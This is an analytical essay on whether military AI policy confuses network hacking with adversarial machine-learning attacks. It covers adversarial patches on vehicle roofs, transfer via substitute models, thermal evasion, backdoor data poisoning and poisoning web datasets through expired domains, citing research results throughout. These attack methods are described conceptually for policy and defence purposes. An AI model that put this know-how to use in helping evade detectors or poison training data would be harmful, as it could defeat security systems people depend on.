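# Cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning in military AI policy: are two kinds of attack treated as one?

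## How does fooling a learned model differ from hacking the system that runs it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a learned model is trained or how it responds to inputs, and of defences against them. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in an ordinary program. Cybersecurity is the older and broader field, and deals with people who break into computers and networks, read what they should not, change code or files, or stop a service from running.

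An opponent can attack a military system that contains a learned model by breaking into the computer that runs the model or, without breaking in, by exposing the model to inputs or training data that make it err. The two attacks require different defences and tests, so it matters whether military AI policies distinguish between them and whether the people who approve such systems check for both.

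Much of the vocabulary comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the US government's technical guidance on computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on learned models. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Many AI systems are also open to attacks on the platforms that host them, which the taxonomy leaves to traditional cybersecurity. The March 2025 edition is still current, since NIST's web page for it lists corrections from April and June 2025 but no successor.

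### One drone, four attacks

A small reconnaissance drone might feed its camera images to a vehicle detector, a learned model that draws a box around each truck or tank and attaches a label and a confidence score. An operator on the ground acts on the boxes. An opponent wants to drive a truck past the drone without a box appearing on the operator's screen.

The opponent might break into the drone's network. Network intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to a computer or network, which is close to the first definition in NIST's glossary entry for *intrusion*. The opponent might get in through a weak password on the ground station or a flaw in the radio link's software. Once inside, they can watch the video, delete boxes before the operator sees them, or shut the feed down.

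With that access the opponent might also replace the model file. This is software tampering, the unauthorised alteration of code, firmware, stored data or model files. The detector would then run on parameters the opponent chose and could, for example, ignore every truck with a white roof. Swapping the model file fits NIST's *tampering* entry, which covers unauthorised changes to a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Vassilev and colleagues also list the direct modification of a trained model as a form of adversarial machine learning, which they call "model poisoning", so one of the four attacks belongs to both fields.

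The opponent could instead paint a pattern on the truck's roof without touching the drone. An evasion attack is an input made to cause a wrong output from an unaltered model. If the opponent computed the pattern for that purpose, it is an adversarial patch. The camera and radio link still work, and the model file on the drone is identical to the one the developer shipped, but no box appears around the truck. Painting one's own truck does not meet NIST's definition of *unauthorized access*, which requires access that violates a security policy, or access without permission to a network, system, application, data or other resource.

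The remaining way to fool a model is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the developer's training data so that the resulting model errs, either generally or on a chosen trigger. Suppose the opponent plants pictures of trucks with an orange square on the roof among the training images, each labeled "shed". Training links the square to the label, and months later the detector labels any truck with an orange square a shed. Vassilev and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning and trace it to a 2017 attack on image classifiers. It usually requires control of both the training data and the later input, since somebody still has to paint the square on the truck. Whether planting the pictures counts as an intrusion depends on how the attacker got them into the training data.

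Security engineers classify damage by which of three properties it harms: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read secrets), integrity (data and systems stay correct) and availability (the service runs when people need it). The table applies these properties to the drone.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What changes | Property that fails | Is there a software fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
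| Network intrusion | Ground station or radio link | Who has access | Confidentiality at once; integrity or availability if the intruder goes further | Yes: repair the flaw, revoke the credentials |
| Tampering with the model file | Storage on the drone, or the server that sends updates | The model's parameters | Integrity of the file | Yes: restore a verified copy and close the way in |
| Painted pattern | The roof of a truck | The scene in front of the camera | Integrity of the output only | No patch; retraining helps in part |
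| Corrupted training images | Any source of the training set | The parameters, by way of normal training | Integrity of the data, then of the output | No patch; find the bad images and retrain |

"Integrity" appears in every row, but its meaning varies. For a file, it means that nobody has changed the contents without permission. Software can check this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and comparing it with a stored value. For a learned model, Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" to describe an attacker forcing the system to misperform against its intended objectives. The painted truck does not change the file on the drone, so the hash still matches. The poisoned model's hash also matches, because the developer computed the stored value after the poisoning.

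### Why a correct program can still err

Most security flaws are mistakes, such as a programmer forgetting to check the length of an input or leaving a default password in place. The painted truck can fool a learned model without any such mistake, and a very simple model shows why.

Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, which makes 10,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "vehicle" if the total exceeds a threshold. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let a picture of a truck score 0.8 above the threshold. The opponent now lowers each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is nothing. But all 10,000 changes push the same way:

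shift in score = change per input × size of weight × number of inputs = 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

The truck's score falls from 0.8 above the threshold to 0.2 below it, and the output is "no vehicle". A change of 0.01 to a pixel is about two and a half steps on the 256-step grey scale of an ordinary digital image, so a person would struggle to see it. The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the limit on each pixel stays fixed while the total effect grows with the number of pixels.

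Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, one eightieth of the shift needed to flip the decision. A tester could feed this classifier noisy pictures for years without finding a failure or learning what an opponent who knows the weights can do.

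The weakness in the example lies in the model's weights, which hold what it has learned. The hardware did every multiplication correctly, and the code has no faulty line for a programmer to fix. A weakness that exists even when all code and hardware work as specified is a model-level vulnerability.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a real linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel, far more than in the drone example. However, the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

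A pattern painted on a roof changes few pixels, but it can change them a lot. In the toy classifier, a mid-grey pixel can move by 0.5 at most, so 160 such pixels (1.6% of the image) are enough to shift the score by 0.8. Unlike a digital alteration, the pattern must also keep working at different distances and angles and in different light, and field experiments are needed to test whether it does.

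### What carries over to deep networks

The detector on a real drone would be a deep network, which has many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps in between. It has no single list of weights for an attacker to use, but it does have a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each pixel would raise the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient in place of the weights and moved every pixel one small step in the direction that would raise the error. One network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

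The growth with image size also carries over, but it is slower because weights shrink as the number of inputs rises, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) observed in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Engineers normally start a network with weights that scale as one over the square root of the number of inputs, so that signals keep a steady strength from layer to layer. For 10,000 inputs that gives 0.01, the figure in the example above. Doubling the resolution in each direction gives 40,000 inputs with weights of 0.005. The worst-case shift is then 2.0, compared with 4.0 if the weights had not changed. Vulnerability therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for networks before training. In their experiments the pattern survived training, but it faded when they penalised large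 gradients strongly enough.

The linear explanation assumes that the network behaves like a single linear function all the way from the original image to the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by counting the separate linear pieces of the network along that path. It found that the two images lie on different pieces, and that the damaging direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. This refutes the assumption as stated, but it seems compatible with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that a linear approximation predicts the amount of damage well in practice. The toy example is therefore a simplified account of the mechanism.

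Another difference gives the defender some hope. A deep network with enough units can represent a function that is flat around each training image and still tells the classes apart, which a linear classifier cannot do, but it is hard to train the network to do so. Goodfellow and colleagues added altered images with correct labels to the training process (adversarial training), which cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. When an altered image still fooled the network, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected, because random changes tend to cancel out.

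Researchers have not settled why small changes to an input can fool deep networks. One influential account holds that the networks rely on patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but do not survive such changes. A newer account points to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to keep apart, so changing one feature also affects others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) treats it as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, so the older explanations may also apply. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) seeks to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which reduces superposition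 because fewer features remain. It still describes the origin of the vulnerability as an open area of research.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a geometric explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a network. It estimates how many independent directions are covered by the set of all images that a standard network assigns to one class with high confidence. The estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of the same class. If the images that count as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, then every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. The network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% under attack, with no pixel changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, but even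 the best remained far from human perception.

Salvatore and colleagues also point out that measured robustness is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness, which matters to anyone certifying a military model. Testers cannot try every possible alteration of an image, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. A better attack may exist that nobody has found. Passing the test therefore shows only that these attacks did not work, although failing it does prove that the model is vulnerable.

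### Retraining is not a patch

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concluded in a primer for policymakers that developers often cannot patch vulnerabilities in learned models as they would patch ordinary software, and that some attacks on these models need little or no access to the victim's system.

The claim that developers "cannot patch" a learned model is mostly right. They can retrain the drone's detector on images of painted trucks and send out a new model file, which looks like a software update to the unit that installs it. But while repairing a faulty length check removes that fault, retraining lowers the success rate of some attacks by an amount the developer has to estimate. The opponent can then compute a new pattern against the new model.

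Vassilev and colleagues describe a poor record for proposed defences. One research team got around ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs. Another circumvented thirteen defences by designing each attack with knowledge of the defence it had to beat, which is what researchers call an adaptive attack. Three approaches have held up better, each at a price:

- Adversarial training, which usually costs accuracy on ordinary images and takes a lot of computing.
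- Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and goes with the most likely answer. It gives a mathematical guarantee, but only for some inputs and only against changes up to a certain total size.
- Formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically and does not yet scale to large ones.

Poisoning is no easier to undo. Filters that screen for odd training images work best when the attacker has corrupted a large share of the data, and less well when the changes are few and careful.

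Such models can still be useful. CSET expects robustness to come mainly from the system around the model, through redundant components and human oversight. For example, the drone might carry a second sensor that does not depend on visible light, or an operator might look at the raw video now and then.

### Where the two kinds of attack meet

The opponent in the toy example had to know the weights to compute the worst direction for each pixel. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works internally and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

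Cybersecurity does protect the model against theft. An intruder who copies the detector's file from a contractor's server can compute patterns that fool it, test thousands in simulation, and paint only the best one. In the NIST taxonomy, model extraction usually means a more laborious process in which the attacker submits queries to a model and reconstructs its architecture or parameters from the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that exact reconstruction is impossible in general and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive, although attackers have recovered useful approximations. Attackers have also recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware, a method that would suit someone with a captured drone. Stealing the file avoids this work and yields the exact weights. Vassilev and colleagues add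 that extraction is often a step towards stronger attacks. Preventing it therefore weakens those attacks too.

Secrecy gives some protection, but the opponent has ways around it. One is to train a substitute model on similar images and compute a pattern that fools it, since adversarial inputs tend to work on more than one model. Vassilev and colleagues report that this transfer works often enough to count as a standard method. Attackers who can query the target directly typically need fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. An enemy cannot query a drone in flight, so in military use the more realistic danger seems to be a substitute model, or a captured or commercially available copy of the detector.

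Real attackers may use simpler methods. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, apparently without computing anything. The military equivalent would be covering a target with a tarpaulin or mud. For the drone, sophisticated patches may be a smaller part of the threat than the research literature suggests, but a crude evasion needs no stolen file, so network security does even less to stop it.

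### The conflation thesis

The conflation thesis, the charge that military policy treats the two kinds of attack as one, consists of two claims. The first is that policies on military AI and autonomy refer to cyber threats in general terms and do not separately require protection against attacks that work through a model's inputs or training data. The second is that approval rests on a security review built around unauthorised access and alteration, so a system can receive its authority to operate (ATO, the formal US decision that a system's security risk is acceptable) even if nobody has tested its model for evasion or poisoning.

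Either part of the thesis can be true without the other. Testers might, on their own initiative, attack the model as well as the network even if the policy calls everything "cyber", and a policy might carefully distinguish the two kinds of attack without any test following from it. The thesis also allows for overlap between the two fields. Both deal with stolen weights and swapped model files, and Vassilev and colleagues write that managing the security of AI systems will require methods from both.

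Fooling a detector and hacking the drone that runs it differ in practice, even if both count as intrusions. NIST defines an intrusion as unauthorised access, but it also lists a broader definition that covers any attempt by people to compromise a resource's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A painted roof is an attempt to compromise the integrity of the detector's output, so under the broader definition the truck's owner has carried out an intrusion, and filing evasion under cybersecurity is not a mistake. This seems correct as a point about language, and it considerably weakens complaints about wording alone. But a search for weak passwords and open ports on the drone would produce the same findings whether or not paint could fool its detector. An approval process with a mandatory evasion test would be strong evidence against the thesis, whatever its designers called the attack.

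## How can an attacker defeat military perception without touching a network?

Painting a pattern on a truck's roof is a physical evasion attack, because it changes the scene itself. Besides paint, attackers have tried printed sheets, materials that block body heat, and metal reflectors. (False radio and laser signals also reach a sensor from outside, but they work differently.)

Many academic papers assume that the attacker alters the image after the camera has taken it. To do that, the attacker would normally have to be inside the defender's network already. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that someone with that access could do far more destructive things than add noise to pictures. Physical attacks are therefore the more realistic worry for a military system, but they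 are harder to carry out, and the evidence on how well they work is mixed.

### What the pattern has to achieve

A pattern that fools a detector in one photograph is of little use to the truck's owner, since the view keeps changing and a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Attackers therefore look for the pattern that works best on average over many simulated views, which researchers call expectation over transformation. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, give a version for decals on vehicle roofs. Without the extra terms that keep the pattern printable, it comes down to this:

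best δ = arg min over δ of E[ L( x′(x, δ, θ, C) ) ]

- δ is the pattern, meaning the colour of every dot in the print.
- x is an image of a scene with the vehicle in it.
- θ is the viewing geometry, which covers the camera's distance and angle and the position of the roof in the image.
- C is one random draw of what happens between the computer file and the camera's pixels: printing error, the way the material reflects light, glare and illumination.
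- x′ is the image x with the pattern added to the roof, as it would look under θ and C.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is confident that the vehicle is there.
- E is the average over many random draws of x, θ and C.
- "arg min over δ" means the pattern that makes this average as small as possible.

Suppose a detector reports a truck when its score exceeds 0.6, and the attacker simulates four views. Pattern A gives a score of 0.1 in one view and 0.9 in the other three, an average of 0.7. Pattern B gives 0.5 in all four. If L is the score, the formula selects B, which hides the truck in every view. But a low average doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. If the threshold were 0.4, B would never hide the truck, while A would hide it in one view.

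A printed pattern is much less effective when it has to work in every view. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated overhead views, using a model that marks each pixel it identifies as part of a vehicle. When they computed a separate printable pattern for each view, the model missed the vehicle in all 24. A single printable pattern, meant for every vehicle and every view, worked in 10. The separate patterns also made the model stop marking 26.2% of the vehicle's pixels outside the area they covered, compared with 3.0% for the single pattern, which mostly hid what was underneath it.

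### Fooling a model the attacker has never seen

An attacker without the enemy's detector has to compute L on a substitute model, and the pattern then has to transfer to the detector. Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by noting that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar functions, so a change that lines up with one model's weights tends to line up with another's.

The toy classifier with 10,000 weights shows how close the match has to be. An attacker who knew the weights could shift the score by 1.0, enough to hide a truck that scored 0.8 above the threshold. Now suppose the attacker has only a substitute, whose weights have the same sign as the real ones for 95% of the pixels. Then 9,500 changes push the right way and 500 push back:

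shift in score = (9,500 − 500) × 0.0001 = 0.9

The classifier still misses the truck. With 75% agreement, the shift is 0.5 and the classifier finds it. With 50% agreement, the changes cancel out, as random noise would.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US research organisation, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target. They started with a small neural network that classified 73% of test photographs correctly. An attacker with the exact weights reduced this to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the network's design, and guessed the design wrongly, still reduced it to 18%. An attacker who knew one of the two reduced it to 15% or 16%. When the researchers heavily blurred the images used to train the attacker's substitute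 network, to imitate a different sensor, accuracy still fell to 20%.

On these numbers, secrecy hardly protects the defender. However, the attacks were made digitally, on small, simple images, and Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case.

Printed patterns seem to transfer much less reliably. Shrestha and colleagues computed a decal to defeat two models and tested it, in simulation, on nine others. They repeated each test with an ordinary printed design of the same size and subtracted the failures it caused. One of the two models the decal was made for lost 12.7 percentage points more vehicles with the decal than with the ordinary design. A larger model from the same family lost only 1.7 points more. Another model lost 59.6 points more, but it had found just 27% of the vehicles in the first place. An attacker who can't test against the real target couldn't know which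 of these results to expect.

Tests on commercial products gave similar results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of cars on sale in the US. Of 30 combinations of attack and system, 28 had no effect. But an attack defeated one system function every time, so the average success rate of 6.67% understates the risk to that system.

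Printing can weaken an attack more when the attacker lacks the model. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) printed and scanned altered images and compared the results with the digital originals. Printing and scanning raised the model's accuracy by 4 percentage points against an attack made with full knowledge of the model, and by 39.6 points against one that only queried it. These alterations were faint and covered whole images, though, and a bold patch may lose less of its effect in printing.

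### Patterns seen from the air

Early results from digital tests looked very good for the attacker. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide aircraft, which are hard to cover quickly with a camouflage net, by digitally adding patterns to them in 850 overhead images. They ran a detector on the altered images and measured its average precision, which falls when the detector misses aircraft or reports ones that are not there.

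A pattern covering 1% of the box around each aircraft reduced average precision to 37.8%. Random noise of the same size left it at 94.0%, so the pattern did far more than hide part of the aircraft. A larger pattern placed beside the aircraft reduced average precision only to 83.3%. The team did not print any of the patterns, so there is no physical success rate to compare with these figures.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested printed patterns on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from a tall building at 40 m and from a drone at 60 m. The detector gives each car a confidence score for the presence of an object. In digital tests, the roof pattern cut this score by 71% in a side street and by 88% in a car park. The printed version cut it by 66% to 80% in the street and by 25%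 to 79% in the car park, depending on the car and the conditions. The ground pattern did better than the roof pattern in digital tests, with a cut of 81%, but worse when printed, with cuts of 57% and 25%.

This is the best field evidence that such patterns work from overhead, but it has three weaknesses:

- A lower score doesn't always hide the car. A car that starts at 0.9 and loses a quarter of its score still has about 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.5 that Du and colleagues used to find cars in their training images.
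- They didn't print random patterns for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns alone cut the score by 22% to 51%, so part of the physical effect may come from simply covering the roof.
- They knew everything about the detector, and computed each pattern on images of the same street or car park where they later used it. An enemy would seldom have both advantages.

No one appears to have independently repeated the experiment. The physical results and frame counts in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) are identical to those of Du and colleagues, and the table's caption cites the earlier paper, although Shrestha and colleagues count the work as separate evidence. Only the digital results are new. In those tests, a computed roof pattern reduced the detector's average precision from 56% to 6%. A random pattern reduced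 it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof rather than from the computed design.

Two other teams tried physical tests and found little or nothing. Hartnett and colleagues hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving around a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m), with and without printed patches in the scene. They ran four versions of a common detector on the footage and called the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". They say they did not explore the options systematically and that some of their evaluations were qualitative. The filming conditions also differed noticeably from the images used to compute the patches, even though one image set showed a vehicle in the California desert. That difference could explain why they failed where Du and colleagues succeeded, but the greater height may matter just as much.

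Shrestha and colleagues used simulation to separate the effects of height and angle. With the camera looking almost straight down, their decal made the model lose the vehicle in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 m, but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, the rate fell with viewing angle, from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

The loss with height is partly a matter of resolution. At the scale they designed for, each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, so a decal 2 m wide spans about 36 pixels:

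pixels across the decal = width of decal ÷ ground covered by one pixel = 2.0 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 36

At twice the height, the decal spans 18 pixels. The camera averages away any detail smaller than a pixel, however carefully the attacker computed it. A better lens would restore the detail, so the height at which a decal stops working depends on the camera.

The same decal barely affected the detectors that draw boxes. It made them lose between 2.9% and 5.3% of vehicles, while the ordinary design of the same size made them lose between 1.1% and 4.9%. For the physical test, the team put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched the simulated heights. None of the 21 attempts at those distances succeeded. The session's one success came at a closer distance, outside the simulated range.

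The 21 failures rule out success rates above about 13% with 95% confidence. At a true rate of 13.3%, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or about 5%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, which is consistent with the physical result. Results for a full-size truck outdoors might differ from both.

### Heat and radar

A thermal camera records the heat an object gives off, so coloured ink does little to fool it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that attackers can't simply reproduce visible-light patterns with hot or cold materials. But they can change the shape of the warm area. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) computed outlines for pieces of heat-blocking material that hide a person from a detector. The physical version succeeded more than 88% of the time at distances beyond 25 m.

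That is far better than any of the overhead results in visible light. It concerns people rather than vehicles, and surveillance and self-driving cars rather than military drones, but it is still evidence against the idea that physical attacks fail as soon as they are tried outside a computer.

The evidence is much weaker for attacks on radar image recognition. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving antenna collects, and works at night and through cloud. Researchers have proposed fooling its target-recognition models with corner reflectors, which are metal shapes that send a strong echo straight back. *SAIPAS* (2025), which simulates such an attack, notes that nobody had yet demonstrated one physically. The literature still calls these attacks "physical", so a reader who goes by titles could easily assume they have been tested in the real world.

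### Is it worth the trouble?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense (DoD) than the academic literature implies. In their scenario, DoD searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and the enemy has to deceive all of them. Designing a working attack takes a lot of knowledge about the target. They argue that there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide something, and that combining several sensors reduces the risk further. Hartnett and colleagues similarly point out that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down.

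I think this argument is largely right about today's printed patches, but parts of it are weaker than they look. Nets are not always the easier option. Adhikari and colleagues turned to patterns because large aircraft and ships are difficult to hide with nets. A patch covering 1% of the bounding box would also be much quicker to lay out than a net, if it worked when printed.

Combining sensors helps only if the system combines them well. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of heat-based attacks on vehicles, describes systems that rely on the thermal camera whenever the ordinary camera detects nothing in the dark. A false heat pattern alone can then determine the combined result. The survey also cites boards of light bulbs, costing about $5, that reduced a thermal detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video.

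A human check may not help either, because in the scenario Zhang and colleagues describe, people review only what the model has flagged. If the model misses the truck, no analyst looks at the picture, though one who did would probably notice the pattern, since most computed patterns are garish. Some researchers are trying to fool the analyst as well. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing designed to hide soldiers from both detectors and people watching drone footage, and reports that it significantly reduces detection rates.

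Zhang and colleagues expect defenders to update a model fairly easily once they discover a particular attack. They say that how soon defenders discover it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

### Stories from the field

In the best-known military example, Marines fooled a detector without using a computed pattern. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the test, which was run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Engineers trained the detector on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to approach it unseen. It missed all eight, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who disguised himself as a fir tree.

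Scharre got the story from a DARPA official. It isn't a published experiment, and it includes no figure for how often the detector found people under normal conditions. The story fits what engineers know about learned models, which often fail on things unlike their training data, but it doesn't show how a current system would perform.

The other example is the car tyres that Russia laid on its bombers. Satellite images from 2023 clearly show them on aircraft at Engels air base, but their purpose is less certain. Some observers thought the tyres were protection against small drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as a way to confuse computer vision. There seems to be no public evidence that any weapon missed a bomber because of them.

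Both stories support the sceptics' point about cost, since boxes and tyres are cheap and the attacker doesn't need to compute a gradient. But they don't show that the detectors are safe, because a detector that a cardboard box can fool has a model-level vulnerability just as much as one that only a carefully computed patch can fool.

### Where a firewall, a login or a code signature would come in

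A firewall filters network traffic, a login checks who is asking for access, and a code signature proves that a file came from its developer unaltered. The table shows the attack on the drone from start to finish.

| Step | Where it happens | Would any of the three stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Get a model to compute against | The defender's server, if the attacker steals the model; otherwise the attacker's own computer | A firewall or login may stop the theft; none of them stops a home-made or public substitute |
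| Compute the pattern | The attacker's own computer | No |
| Put the pattern on the roof | The attacker's own truck | No |
| The camera films the truck | Open air | No; light needs no password |
| The model misses the truck | The drone | No; the signature is valid because the file is genuine |
| The video reaches the operator without a box | The defender's network | No; this is normal traffic from an authorised drone |

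Once the pattern is in the scene, none of the three controls has anything to block.

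## When is data poisoning an intrusion, and when is it not?

Data poisoning is harder to classify than a painted roof, because the attacker has to get corrupted data into the developer's training set, and only some ways of doing that involve unauthorised access to a computer. The three main ways are to break into the training environment, corrupt a dataset or pretrained model that a supplier delivers, or plant data where the developer will collect it. The finished model may have the same flaw in each case.

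### How a backdoor gets into a model

The planted pictures of trucks with orange squares, labelled "shed", give the drone's detector a backdoor: a hidden rule that it follows only when a chosen trigger, here the square, appears in its input. A toy formula shows why training produces the rule. Suppose the detector reports a truck when this score is above zero:

score = t − w × q

Here t is the evidence for a truck from the rest of the picture, q is 1 if there is an orange square and 0 if there isn't, and w is a weight set by training. An ordinary truck has t = 0.8. Fitting the false label on a poisoned picture requires a score below zero, so training raises w above 0.8. Clean pictures have no square, so q is 0, w has no effect on their scores, and training on them doesn't bring w back down.

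A real detector has no separate weight for orange squares, but it can behave much as if it did. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes infected detectors that perform normally on ordinary inputs but fail to detect objects when the trigger is present.

### Why a high test score doesn't reveal it

Say the developer has 10,000 test pictures and a clean model gets 9,400 of them right. If no test picture contains an orange square, the backdoored model can also get 9,400 right. Now suppose that five of the trucks it would otherwise have found happen to carry orange squares. It gets all five wrong, and its accuracy falls from 94.00% to 93.95%. Chance alone moves the result of a test this size by more than that:

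typical variation = √(0.94 × 0.06 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.24 percentage points

So the test score looks fine, although the model misses every truck that the opponent has painted.

Testers could try triggers, but they would have to guess the right one. Twenty colours, ten shapes and ten sizes make 2,000 combinations, and trying each on 50 trucks takes 100,000 altered pictures. The trigger also needn't be a coloured shape. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier attacks on detectors that used a particular T-shirt and a basketball as triggers.

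IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme to find backdoors in finished models, because organisations that buy a model often can't see its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It needs more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

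Neither approach can show that a model is free of backdoors. Reese and colleagues say that techniques developed for one kind of model often fail on another, and that nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as linking cows with grass. An opponent may be able to exploit such a shortcut without poisoning any data.

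### Break-ins and bad suppliers

Breaking into the developer's servers to add pictures or change labels is an intrusion, followed by tampering with stored data. Logins and access logs help against it, as do hashes if the developer computed them before the break-in.

Attacks through a supplier are harder to classify. If somebody hacks a labelling contractor, that is an intrusion, but into a network that the military may not run. If a dishonest employee of the contractor falsifies labels using a valid login, nobody has broken in. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes such an attack on image classifiers. The attacker changes only the labels and doesn't need to know how the model is built. Because the training pictures are untouched, their hashes would still match the originals.

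People can check the labels by hand, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a human inspector would be likely to catch mislabelled samples. But the inspector has to look at the right ones. If 500 pictures out of a million are bad and the inspector checks 1,000 at random, the chance of seeing even one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

A single wrong label also looks like an honest mistake.

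A pretrained model is even harder to check, since the buyer may get no labels. If the supplier trained it on poisoned data and then signed the file, the signature is still valid. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, advises buyers to consider requiring formal certification that datasets and models are free of known compromised data. That is sensible, but an honest supplier may unknowingly certify a poisoned dataset or model.

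### Planting data for the developer to collect

The best-documented way to plant data is to buy expired domain names. Many large image datasets are lists of links with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Anyone who buys a website's expired domain name can put a different picture at the same link. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

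The researchers bought some expired domains for each of ten datasets. They served no pictures from these domains, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the possible damage, they swapped 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted picture 60% of the time. This attack targets one chosen picture and has no reusable trigger, so unlike the orange square, it is not a backdoor.

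Buying a domain that hosts pictures in a training dataset is not an intrusion, because the attacker owns the domain and the developer's own software requests the pictures. A standard security control can still stop the attack. If the dataset includes a hash of each original picture, the developer can discard any that have changed.

A strict hash check rejects images that were harmlessly resized as well as those that were maliciously swapped. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million of the roughly 408 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed within nine months of its release, so such a check would have discarded some 45% of the dataset. None of the changes they examined appeared malicious.

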